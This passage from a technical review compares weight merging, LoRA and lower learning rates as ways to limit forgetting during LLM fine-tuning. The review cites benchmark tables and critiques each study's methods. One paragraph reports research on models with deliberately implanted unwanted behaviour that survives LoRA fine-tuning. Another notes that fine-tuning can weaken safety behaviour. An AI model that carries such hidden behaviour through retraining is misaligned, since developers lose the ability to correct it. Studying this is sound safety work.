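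It is less clear how much ability WARP preserves. It scored higher than Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six ability benchmarks in the paper, by 1.2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 11.2 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. But Gemma 1.1 is a different model with its own post-training, and measuring forgetting would require the scores of the SFT model that WARP started from. KL can't replace those scores because it counts every change in the outputs, including the intended improvements. A model could also keep a low KL on conversation prompts and still get worse at translation.

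### Merging at every step

Lu, Yu and colleagues argue in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* that averaging weights once at the end of training can only trade one fixed set of abilities for another, while merging at every training step can steer the model toward weights that are good at both.

At each step, the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, computes its usual small change s. The method then mixes in a little of τ, the update that SFT had made to the pretrained model:

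θ ← θ + (1 − w) F(s) + w F(τ)

The weight w sets how strongly τ influences training. The paper calls it α, but it is the share of the earlier update, so it works in the opposite direction to the mixing share used here. F sets some entries of an update to zero. One version of the method, OnDARE, chooses those entries at random, as the existing merging technique DARE does. The other, OnTIES, follows TIES, which keeps only the largest entries and, where two updates change a model weight in opposite directions, discards the smaller change.

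The team trained three models with DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs. Two were SFT versions of Qwen1.5, and the third was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preference data. In the table, the first number is an average over ability benchmarks and the second is the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades out of ten.

| Method | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
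|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 41.8 / 4.37 | 57.3 / 6.97 | 57.7 / 7.97 |
| Ordinary DPO | 41.8 / 4.59 | 58.4 / 7.18 | 58.0 / 8.04 |
| DPO, then plain averaging | 42.0 / 4.56 | 58.2 / 6.90 | 56.8 / 8.15 |
| DPO with a tuned KL penalty | 42.2 / 4.59 | 58.5 / 6.95 | 59.0 / 8.12 |
| DPO with random dropping only | 42.1 / 4.62 | 58.3 / 7.07 | 58.2 / 8.18 |
| OnDARE | 42.3 / 4.83 | 59.5 / 7.30 | 59.3 / 8.23 |

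OnDARE has the best score in every column. The ordinary DPO baseline was fairly strong, because the team tried six learning rates for it, from 0.0000001 to 0.00005. OnDARE leads ordinary DPO by 0.12 to 0.24 on MT-Bench, and this lead is probably real, because repeated grading of the same model varies by about 0.05.

Ordinary DPO caused no forgetting on average for OnDARE to reduce. All three models scored at least as well on the ability benchmarks after DPO as before it. Scores did fall in some individual categories, and OnDARE did not always restore them. On the smallest model, function calling (producing correctly formatted requests to other software) fell from 70.8 to 67.5 with ordinary DPO and to 65.8 with OnDARE. On the Llama model, about 70% of OnDARE's gain in average ability came from one test, which checks that answers do not switch language partway through. The gain on that test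 amounts to 16 of its 244 prompts.

It is also unclear how the method works. The row for random dropping comes from an existing method, ChildTuning, which Lu and colleagues describe as OnDARE with w set to zero, so the gap between the two rows should show what τ contributes. But the best w in their tests was 0.0000005. One pass through the data takes about 480 steps, which at that setting would add only 0.02% of the SFT update. An addition that small seems unlikely to protect anything. Lu and colleagues also warn that large values make training unstable, although by the formula even the largest value tested, 0.0001, would add only about 5% of the SFT update in a pass. The software may scale the term in a way the formula omits, or OnDARE may have gained from having one more setting to tune.

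MT-Bench scores fell toward those of ordinary DPO as the team lengthened the interval between merges from 5 to 200 steps. The ability scores fell less, which suggests that frequent merging improves reward more than it helps retention. The method protected the model more clearly when little else constrained training. With β cut to 0.001 on Qwen1.5-7B, ordinary DPO lowered the MT-Bench score to 6.25, below the SFT model's score, while OnTIES stayed above 6.9.

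### Splitting the instruction data

In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) applied merging to instruction tuning. They had noticed that scores on knowledge and reasoning tests rose early in SFT and then declined as the model saw more examples. Neither removing low-quality examples nor mixing in an equal amount of pretraining text prevented the decline. They concluded that ordinary forgetting was probably not the main cause, and suggested that the model was learning quirks of the training data.

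Their evidence was that early in training, the loss fell about equally on training examples and held-out examples, but by the end it was falling nearly 20 times as fast on the training examples. So most of what the model was still learning did not carry over to new examples.

The remedy is to divide the data at random into four parts, train a separate model on each, and average the four with equal weight. Averaging dilutes the quirks particular to each model and keeps what all four have learned. Together, the four models need about as much training as one model trained on all the data. Fu and colleagues trained with LoRA on Tülu-V2-mix, a collection of about 326,000 examples, and used Llama-2-7B for the main experiments.

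| Method | Mean of nine ability tests | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 30.1 | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 32.9 | 4.86 |
| SFT with an L2 penalty | 33.0 | 4.61 |
| SFT with replay of pretraining text | 32.7 | 4.78 |
| Average of models trained on all the data | 32.6 | 5.04 |
| Split, train and average | 34.5 | 5.19 |

The split-and-average model beat ordinary SFT on all nine tests and followed instructions better. It also beat a model soup made by averaging models trained on the full data with different settings. Fu and colleagues think that models trained on the same data share too many quirks for averaging to remove. Sorting the examples by meaning before dividing them worked no better than dividing them at random.

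Llama-2-7B showed no forgetting on these tests, since it scored higher after ordinary SFT than before on every one. Ordinary SFT did lower four of Mistral-7B's nine scores and four of Baichuan-2-7B's, by 0.1 to 2.2 points. Splitting and averaging brought six of these eight scores back above the pretrained level and recovered part of the loss on the other two.

The experiment does not show whether averaging caused the improvement. Each of the four models trained for a quarter as long as the ordinary SFT model, and averaging makes the update smaller still wherever the four disagree. If scores decline late in SFT, stopping a single model earlier or using a lower learning rate might also avoid the decline. The baselines in the table do not include ordinary SFT stopped at its best point, which would test this.

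Fu and colleagues also tried TIES and DARE in place of plain averaging. The mean scores across the nine tests were 33.2 for TIES and 33.8 for DARE, compared with 34.5 for plain averaging. *Merge to Learn* (2024) likewise found that neither method improved on weighted averaging.

### Why models trained with reinforcement learning merge better

How well merging works also depends on how the models were trained. In *Enough is as good as a feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B for each of five tasks: math, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking search results. They trained one version with SFT and the other with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The researchers then merged the models in pairs and measured how much of each skill remained.

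Plain averaging lowered the SFT models' average score by 26% and the GRPO models' by 17%. TIES lowered them by 23% and 7%. (The paper reports the two SFT losses as 22% and 19%, but those figures are based on an average that does not match its own task scores.) The pattern also held for two other reinforcement-learning algorithms and for models with 3 and 24 billion weights.

TIES did much better than plain averaging here, unlike in the experiments of Fu and colleagues. The difference probably comes from what the models had learned. Averaging two models trained on different tasks halves the update that each task needs, even if the updates do not conflict. When four models are trained on samples of the same instruction data, their updates have a shared component, which averaging preserves.

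The first of three reasons Ren and colleagues give for the advantage of reinforcement learning is that the model trains on its own answers, to which it already assigns high probability, so the weights need to change less. For math, the weight update had a length of 6.50 with SFT, 2.36 with SFT on answers the model had written itself, and 0.78 with GRPO.

The second reason is that reinforcement learning eases off as the model improves. It weights each answer by its advantage, meaning the reward minus the average reward for that prompt. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the model is right with probability p, the average size of the advantage is

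p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The average size of the advantage is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and under 0.1 at p = 0.95. SFT updates don't shrink in this way, and they keep pushing the model toward the reference answers after it has learned the task. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the average size shrinks less. It becomes 2√(p(1 − p)), which is still 0.44 at p = 0.95.

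The third reason is that reinforcement learning also uses wrong answers. When the team ignored these during training, the models scored lower and lost more performance when merged.

The first two reasons both depend on shorter updates, and the experiments do not separate length from other possible effects of reinforcement learning. One test moved a model's weights toward those of a model trained on another task. This damaged SFT models and hardly affected GRPO models, while random changes of the same length harmed neither, so the direction of an update clearly matters. But the GRPO updates were 7 to 11 times shorter than the SFT ones, so the two kinds of model did not move the same distance. An SFT run with a learning rate low enough to give an equally short update would have been a more informative comparison.

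Merging two task models also differs from averaging an aligned model with its predecessor. The result is still relevant to the alignment tax, because a short update leaves less forgetting to undo. It is consistent with three 2025 studies, cited in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), that found much less forgetting after reinforcement learning than after SFT.

Merging an SFT model with a reinforcement-learning model can work less well. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025) tested this on models that reason about images. As the SFT model's share rose, scores rose on one benchmark and fell on the other four, roughly in step. A share of 0.25 gave the highest average, but most results were compromises between the two models, and TIES worked poorly.

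### Merging to restore or add safety

The same operation can protect alignment. If training an aligned model on medical text makes it less safe, safety is the old ability being forgotten, and averaging with the original aligned model should restore some of it. A related approach is to train safety separately and merge it in. *Merge to Learn* compares this with continuing to train the general model and with retraining it on all the data, looking at exaggerated refusals, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. At equal general ability, the merged models complied with far more of these harmless requests than models from either alternative. Merging improved the trade-off between general skill and compliance but did not remove it, since changing the share of the safety model still raised one and lowered the other.

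### The costs

Developers need more compute or memory to train with these methods. WARP needs at least two reinforcement-learning runs per round, though they can run in parallel. Online merging needs memory for a second set of parameters as large as the model, and it does not work with LoRA unless the SFT stage also used LoRA. Developers seem willing to accept extra work for some form of merging. *Command A* (2025), a report on a Cohere model, calls the merging of separately trained expert models a core feature of its training. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes merging three models from different phases of one preference-training run, and an experiment that also included the original base model in the merge.

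Merging also requires choosing the shares. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), which presents a method for merging models between rounds of DPO, calls this choice central to whether merging works. The best choice can depend on the goal. In WARP, starting the second round from a share of 0.5 worked better at high KL, and 0.3 worked better when KL was below 65. A bad choice can also greatly reduce ability. Across the values of w that Lu and colleagues tried on their smallest model, average ability ranged from 7.4 to 41.8.

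Choosing among merged models requires scoring them on benchmarks. For their plain merging baselines, Lu and colleagues searched five weights and up to three settings for how many entries to keep. If the same benchmarks are used both to choose the best of fifteen candidates and to report its final result, that candidate will look somewhat better than it is. Separate test questions would correct for this, but they would not reveal damage to an ability that none of the benchmarks covers.

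## The case for low-rank updates

Averaging and merging change an update after training, while LoRA restricts it from the start. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method as a way to save memory, and other researchers later tested whether it also reduces forgetting.

### How LoRA works

Each weight matrix W₀ turns a list of numbers entering a layer into another list. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

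W = W₀ + γBA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. BA therefore has the same shape as W₀, but its rank cannot exceed r. Training adjusts only A and B. The scale factor γ is usually c/r, where c is a constant that the user chooses. (Papers on LoRA write this constant as α, but it has nothing to do with the mixing share.)

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models with 7 billion weights, contains about 16.8 million numbers, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. At rank 16, A and B contain 65,536 numbers each, so LoRA trains 131,072, or 0.8% of the total. At rank 256, it trains 12.5%.

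A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as before. At least one of the two has to start away from zero. Write G for the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of W. The gradient is then γBᵀG for A and γGAᵀ for B, so if both matrices were zero, neither would ever move. With B at zero and A random, the first step changes only B. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, that step changes W by

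−ηγ² G AᵀA

Full fine-tuning would change W by −ηG. LoRA's first step is the same step passed through the r random directions in A. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compressing the gradient and then decompressing it. Once B is no longer zero, training also updates A and can turn its directions toward more useful ones.

LoRA saves memory because it trains fewer weights, and common optimizers store one or two extra numbers for each weight they train. For GPT-3, it cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, the user can add γBA to W₀ and run the model at its original speed. Adding only a fraction α of γBA gives exactly a weighted average of the models before and after training, so LoRA and weight averaging are easy to combine.

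### Why a restricted update might forget less

For an input x, the update adds γBAx to the matrix's output. In the 4,096-wide example at rank 16, A reduces x to 16 numbers, and B computes the update's output from those alone. The update therefore has no effect along 4,080 of the 4,096 independent input directions. If the old abilities depend mostly on those 4,080 directions, the update should do them little harm.

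Hu, Shen and colleagues give a reason to hope that restricting updates to a low rank does little to limit learning. They hypothesized that the weight changes a task requires have a low "intrinsic rank", and in some tests on GPT-3 a rank of one or two was enough, although its matrices allow ranks up to 12,288. If they are right, many of the changes in full fine-tuning are unnecessary for the new task, and LoRA avoids them.

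Training turns LoRA's matrix A toward whatever directions help with the new data, even if old tasks depend on them. A low rank also doesn't limit the size of the update, since even a rank-1 update can be arbitrarily large. Only experiments can therefore show whether LoRA reduces forgetting.

### Code and mathematics

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training Llama-2-7B on programming and math, using both continued pretraining and instruction tuning for each. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used about 110,000 solved programming exercises (73 million tokens) or 395,000 solved math problems (103 million tokens), and ran for up to 16 passes through the data (epochs).

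They applied LoRA to all the attention and feed-forward matrices at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and tuned the learning rate for each method. They used HumanEval to measure new skill in programming and GSM8K to measure new skill in math. To measure retained ability, they averaged accuracy on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and WinoGrande (identifying what an ambiguous pronoun refers to).

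The table gives results for instruction tuning on code, in percent.

| Method | New skill, 4 epochs | Retained, 4 epochs | Retained, 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 35.8 | 65.2 | 60.9 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 41.7 | 63.2 | 50.9 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 49.8 | 63.1 | 51.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 47.0 | 51.2 | 41.4 |

At the ranks most people use, 16 and 64, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. After 16 epochs, LoRA at rank 64 retained 50.9%, compared with 41.4% for full fine-tuning. That gap alone does not show a better trade-off, because the rank-64 model never learned to program as well as the fully fine-tuned one.

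LoRA at rank 256 scored 49.8% on HumanEval after four epochs, about the same as full fine-tuning's best score of 49.7%, which took eight epochs. At those points, the retained score was 63.1% for LoRA and 44.6% for full fine-tuning. This 18.5-point difference is the strongest result in LoRA's favor.

In the other three kinds of training, the differences were much smaller or favored full fine-tuning. The next table pairs models with similar levels of new skill, listing new skill first and retained ability second.

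| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.7 / 44.6 (8 epochs) | 49.8 / 63.1 (4 epochs) |
| Code, continued pretraining | 21.8 / 59.9 (4 billion tokens) | 22.4 / 61.7 (20 billion tokens) |
| Math, instruction tuning | 64.1 / 59.9 (2 epochs) | 62.5 / 59.9 (4 epochs) |
| Math, continued pretraining | 22.4 / 62.9 (4 billion tokens) | 20.3 / 62.0 (16 billion tokens) |

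Biderman and colleagues conclude, with caveats, that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for math. In continued pretraining on code, LoRA's retained score was 1.8 points higher, but it needed five times as much data. Full fine-tuning went on to reach 26.3% on HumanEval, which no LoRA model matched, though its retained score fell to 54.5%. In continued pretraining on math, full fine-tuning reached 29.3% on GSM8K with a retained score of 61.8%, while LoRA's best GSM8K score was 20.3%.

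For instruction tuning on math, the curves for LoRA and full fine-tuning are close and seem to cross. After one epoch, full fine-tuning scored 60.4% on GSM8K and 59.8% on the retention measure. LoRA at rank 256 did slightly better after two epochs, scoring 60.7% on both. Full fine-tuning was ahead only at higher GSM8K scores.

LoRA's advantage was largest on code, where full fine-tuning forgot most. The math data contains a lot of ordinary English, so it is closer to Llama-2's pretraining data than Python is, and training on it caused less forgetting. The large gap on code also depends on the learning rate, which Biderman and colleagues chose only by how well the model learned the new skill. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) objects that full fine-tuning also forgets less at a lower learning rate.

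### Regularization and the rank of full updates

Biderman and colleagues tested whether LoRA acts only as a regularizer, a general restraint on training. They compared it with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and attention dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention calculation. In instruction tuning on code, these two methods learned and forgot about as much as full fine-tuning, while LoRA at rank 256 learned as much and forgot less.

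These were fairly weak baselines for reducing forgetting. People mainly use them to prevent overfitting, and weight decay pulls the weights toward zero rather than toward the earlier model's weights. The comparison did not include weight averaging or a penalty on distance from the earlier weights, both of which Lin and colleagues tested.

LoRA also kept the model's answers more varied than full fine-tuning did. When the team sampled 50 solutions to each HumanEval problem, the original model gave the most distinct solutions, the fully fine-tuned model gave the fewest, and the LoRA model was in between. The measure is rough because it counts solutions that differ only in formatting as distinct.

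Biderman and colleagues then tested whether the full updates had the low rank that Hu, Shen and colleagues had hypothesized. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and gives the strength of each. In one 4,096-wide attention matrix, it took more than 1,500 directions to account for 90% of the update from continued pretraining on code. After only 250 million tokens, the updates had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA ranks, and they rose with further training.

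Full fine-tuning does not find low-rank updates by itself, at least in this setting. A low-rank update might still be enough, because many of the directions in the full fine-tuning update could be noise. The paper shows that adding small random numbers to a matrix produces a similar spread of directions. Its rank measurements do not cover instruction tuning, where LoRA at rank 256 kept up with full fine-tuning.

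### A test on instruction data

Most alignment training does not use code or math alone. In an appendix, Biderman and colleagues repeated the comparison on Tülu-v2-mix, an instruction collection that mixes conversations with math, science, code and other tasks. Fu and colleagues later used the same collection for merging. The table gives the MT-Bench score, followed by the retained score in percent. The pretrained model scored 2.74 on MT-Bench.

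| Method | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 5.68 / 65.0 | 6.00 / 65.7 | 5.71 / 65.7 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 5.60 / 64.9 | 5.73 / 65.5 | 5.94 / 64.7 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 5.79 / 65.3 | 5.83 / 64.9 | 5.89 / 62.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5.83 / 66.0 | 5.84 / 65.2 | 5.86 / 62.1 |

Even rank 16 matched full fine-tuning in conversation, within the test's margin of error. It did worse on math, where its best GSM8K score was 28.0%, compared with 32.4% for full fine-tuning.

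After two epochs, LoRA had no advantage in retention. Full fine-tuning had the highest retained score of the four, though it beat rank 256 by less than a point. Full fine-tuning fell behind only with longer training, and by six epochs it retained 3.6 points less than rank 16. But the extra training had barely improved its conversation score and had lowered its math score, so a developer could have avoided most of the loss by stopping after two epochs. On the data most like alignment data, then, low-rank LoRA mainly reduced the forgetting caused by training for too long.

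### Does LoRA have to learn less?

If LoRA forgets less only because it learns less, it moves a model along the same trade-off curve as full fine-tuning. Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025) argue in *LoRA Without Regret* that LoRA need not learn less. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, trying a range of learning rates for each. For supervised training they used Tulu 3, a collection of instruction data, and OpenThoughts3, a set of worked reasoning problems. They measured how well each model predicted the text because this is less noisy than benchmark scores.

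High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning learned at almost the same pace. Lower ranks kept pace at first and then fell behind, sooner at rank 1 than at higher ranks. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to the limited capacity of the adapter (the trained pair of matrices A and B), which learns more slowly as it fills up with information.

In earlier work, networks stored roughly 2 bits per trained parameter. Each token of a typical training text carries about 1 bit of information that the model could not have predicted. The total across all tokens is an upper limit on what there is to memorize, and learning general patterns should take less capacity.

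These figures fit part of what Biderman and colleagues found. On Llama-2-7B, rank 256 trains about 640 million parameters, enough to hold some 1.3 billion bits. Twenty billion tokens of Python could contain 20 billion bits, far more than that, and LoRA did fall behind full fine-tuning on them. The programming exercises contain about 73 million bits, and rank 256 kept up. But rank 16 should also have room for the exercises, at about 80 million bits, and it still scored 11 points below full fine-tuning after four epochs, so by this estimate capacity cannot be the whole explanation.

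Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity. In supervised training, every token of the answer tells the model something. In the kind of reinforcement learning that Thinking Machines Lab tested, the model writes a whole answer and then receives a single reward. If the reward only marks the answer as right or wrong, it carries at most one bit. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 math problems with 32 answers to each:

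10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in this model, more than nine for every bit of feedback, so the adapter has ample capacity to absorb it. In the experiments, rank 1 reached the same peak reward as full fine-tuning, within the noise. Low ranks also did about as well as full fine-tuning with Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of math problems.

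A rank-1 update with enough capacity may still be unable to make the right change, so the experiments matter more than the count. But those experiments used rewards for correct answers, while RLHF uses a reward model's graded score. A score with 16 distinguishable levels could carry 4 bits per answer, so the total in this example would be 1.28 million bits, still well below 3 million. The count applies less well to DPO, which trains directly on the text of answers.

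LoRA matched full fine-tuning only under certain conditions. It had to cover the feed-forward layers, since applying it only to the attention layers worked worse even with the same number of trained weights. Large training batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not fix this. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning; a fit across 14 models put the multiplier at 9.8.

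LoRA and full fine-tuning work best at different learning rates, which also weakens the evidence for averaging. Lin and colleagues mostly trained LoRA at the same rate as full fine-tuning, so their finding that averaging has a better trade-off curve might not hold against a better-tuned LoRA.

LoRA may also require less computation. For a matrix of width N, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and N² to compute the gradient of the weights. LoRA replaces the weight-gradient step with a much smaller calculation, for a total of 2N² + 6Nr at rank r. At a width of 4,096, this is 67% of the multiplications for full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments, also reports about 67%. In practice, the saving depends on the software,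 and Biderman and colleagues found that standard versions of LoRA tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning.

### Does LoRA still forget less when it learns as much?

Thinking Machines Lab measured learning but not forgetting. Its results counter the complaint that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning, but they don't show whether LoRA still forgets less when it learns as much.

One of the team's explanations suggests that LoRA might not forget less than full fine-tuning. A small training step on one text changes the model's predictions on another by an amount that depends on how closely the two texts' gradients align. When LoRA covers all the layers, these relationships are approximately the same as in full fine-tuning, which would explain why both methods learn at the same pace early in training. If the approximation also holds for text from old tasks, LoRA should disturb those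 tasks about as much as full fine-tuning does. This could be why the two methods had such similar retained scores after two epochs on Tülu-v2-mix. The approximation is less likely to hold with heavier training, such as 16 epochs on code.

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with rank-16 LoRA on the attention layers for adding knowledge to Qwen2.5-1.5B. Across four question sets, the fully fine-tuned model learned to answer 549 questions and forgot 703, while the LoRA model learned 551 and forgot 705. With learning nearly equal, LoRA did not reduce forgetting, although the comparison covers only one small model and one kind of training.

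Rank may also matter less than it seems. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) applied LoRA with ranks from 8 to 256 to Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already aligned. The training data was either instruction data or news articles published after the model's release. Forgetting was measured as the fine-tuned model's error in predicting the original model's next-token choices on Wikipedia text.

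Forgetting rose linearly as the loss on the new data fell, and nearly the same line fitted every rank. This linear fit explained 94.5% of the variation in forgetting on the instruction data and 97.4% on the news data. A higher rank or a longer run increased both learning and forgetting, following a power law. In these experiments, neither a lower rank nor early stopping reduced forgetting for a given amount of learning.

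Biderman and colleagues' results on code do not fit a single line. After four epochs, ranks 64 and 256 had almost the same retained score, but rank 256 scored 8 points higher on the new skill. These results may disagree with Kalajdzievski's because the measures differ. Kalajdzievski's measure counts every change in predictions, including harmless ones. In one example, the fine-tuned model answered 32.8% of ARC questions differently from the original, but its accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%.

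All of Kalajdzievski's runs used LoRA, so they cannot show whether full fine-tuning would cause more forgetting for the same fine-tuning performance. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) gives a later scaling law, but it covers only full fine-tuning and starts from different models. In one of Kalajdzievski's examples, LoRA training on news weakened the model's safety behavior, so a low-rank update can undo alignment as well as older abilities.

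### A large reduction in a small model

The largest reported reduction in forgetting comes from a much smaller model. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT-base, a 2018 language model used mainly to classify text, on four tasks in turn. Average forgetting across five runs was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA at rank 8. However, LoRA's final accuracy across the four tasks was lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning.

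These figures also show roughly how much each method had learned before any forgetting. Forgetting is averaged over the first three tasks, because nothing follows the fourth, while final accuracy is averaged over all four. The average accuracy just after training on each task was therefore

final accuracy + ¾ × forgetting

This gives about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Always choosing the more common answer would also score about 60% on these four tests, so LoRA may have caused almost no forgetting because the model had barely learned from the fine-tuning.

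The learning rate is the likely cause. Pandey used 0.00002 for both methods, but results from Thinking Machines Lab suggest that LoRA needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning. The same problem affects a follow-up test in which forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% of the weights were frozen. Pandey takes this as evidence that freezing most of the model protects a stable set of shared features, but a mostly frozen model trained at a low rate may also have learned too little to forget much.

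Pandey also tried elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which trains every weight but penalizes changes to those that mattered most for earlier tasks. EWC led to much more forgetting than LoRA, at 15.5%, but had the highest final accuracy, at 67.0%. A user who wants a model that can do all four tasks would prefer it to the other two methods.

### Adding protection to LoRA

The idea behind EWC can also make LoRA more selective. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, first estimate how much each number in A and B matters to old tasks, using a small sample of text from those tasks. They then add a penalty to the training loss:

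λ × sum of (importance × change²)

A parameter's importance is the squared gradient of the old loss with respect to that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The parameters in A initially have no importance because their gradient is zero while B is zero, so the penalty acts only on B.

The team trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K at rank 16 and measured retained ability with the same three tests that Biderman and colleagues used. The table also includes an L2 penalty, which treats every number in A and B as equally important, and MIGU, an existing method that updates only weights linked to strong activity in the network. All scores are percentages.

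| Method | Retained ability | New skill (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| Importance penalty, set for retention | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| Importance penalty, set for learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| L2 penalty, set for retention | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| L2 penalty, set for learning | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| MIGU, set for retention | 63.8 | 25.3 |

With the retention setting, the importance penalty preserved 4.0 more points of old ability than plain LoRA and reduced new skill by 0.8 points, which is less than the variation between runs. A good deal of plain LoRA's forgetting was therefore avoidable, and the penalty improved the trade-off between old ability and new skill as well as shifting it.

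Knowing which weights matter helped less than this comparison suggests. When tuned to favor learning, the L2 penalty did almost as well as the importance penalty, and MIGU did at least as well as both. The importance penalty was clearly better only when the goal was to retain as much as possible, where the L2 penalty gave up more than 6 points of new skill.

Sliwa and colleagues took their samples of old tasks from the same three datasets they used to measure forgetting, but a developer may not know which abilities fine-tuning will weaken. A sample from WinoGrande or ARC alone still reduced forgetting on all three tests, so some of the protection carries over to related tasks, though perhaps not to translation or programming.

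Some of the many other LoRA variants aim to reduce forgetting by avoiding strong new directions in the update, often called intruder dimensions. Plain LoRA is a reasonable place to start. A study by He and colleagues found that, when well tuned, it learned as well as or better than most of its variants. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), it had the lowest average forgetting of six methods in 9 of 12 settings.

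### Retaining unwanted behavior

LoRA can preserve old behavior that the developer wants to remove. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) took models with deliberately implanted unwanted behavior and fine-tuned them on clean data. The behavior usually survived LoRA almost intact, while full fine-tuning often removed part of it, though not on every task. In alignment, developers want to remove some of what a model learned in pretraining, such as a readiness to give harmful answers. They can't tell from retained scores on ability tests whether fine-tuning has removed it.

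## The case that a smaller learning rate does as well

Weight averaging and LoRA both limit how far fine-tuning can change a model. A lower learning rate does too, and it needs no new method. The skeptics' strongest claim is that full fine-tuning with a low enough learning rate matches or beats both methods. They argue that the methods looked good because researchers compared them with full fine-tuning at a learning rate chosen only for how well the model learned.

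### Similar gains with far less forgetting

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found that there is often a learning rate that gives most of the learning with little of the forgetting. They repeated SFT experiments in which other researchers had reported severe forgetting, and changed only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples used for each step).

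In one set of experiments, instruction-tuned Llama models were trained on either MMLU or IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The table gives the change in points on the new task, then the average change on five other tests, including math and refusing harmful requests.

| Model and new task | Higher rate | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 |
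| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 |

At the lower learning rates, forgetting never exceeded 4 points, compared with 21 to 33 points at the higher ones. The models trained at the lower rates also learned more on MMLU, but they learned 4.4 and 1.6 points less on IFEval.

Less training alone doesn't explain the results of the lower-rate runs. In the first row, the learning rate fell from 0.00005 to 0.00001 and the batch size from 128 to 16. Both runs made two passes through the data, so the lower-rate run took eight times as many steps at a fifth of the rate. Rate multiplied by steps, a rough limit on how far the weights can move, was 1.6 times as large in that run, yet it forgot nothing. Because both settings changed, this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

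Joshi and colleagues also tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size on Qwen2.5-7B. With the combination that produced the most learning on chemistry questions, the model gained 36.8 points on chemistry and lost 8.5 on older abilities. With another, it gained 34.6 and lost only 1.4. The extra 2.2 points of learning came with 7.1 more points of forgetting. The pattern was the same for the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

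### How one setting per method can mislead

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang compared full fine-tuning with LoRA by trying four or five learning rates for each method and testing checkpoints throughout each run. This gave a trade-off curve for each method rather than a single point.

The researchers first pretrained two versions of GPT-2, each with about 123 million weights, on 8 billion tokens of web text. One version used AdamW, the most common optimizer, and the other used Muon, a newer one. They then fine-tuned both on math, code and general instructions. They measured learning by the loss on new data and forgetting by the loss on web text.

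Full fine-tuning had the best curve when it used the same optimizer as pretraining, whichever optimizer that was. The team calls this optimizer-model consistency. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Higher LoRA ranks came closer to full fine-tuning but did not match it. When the team trained Llama-2-7B on math problems and measured accuracy instead of loss, full fine-tuning with AdamW again had a better curve than LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256.

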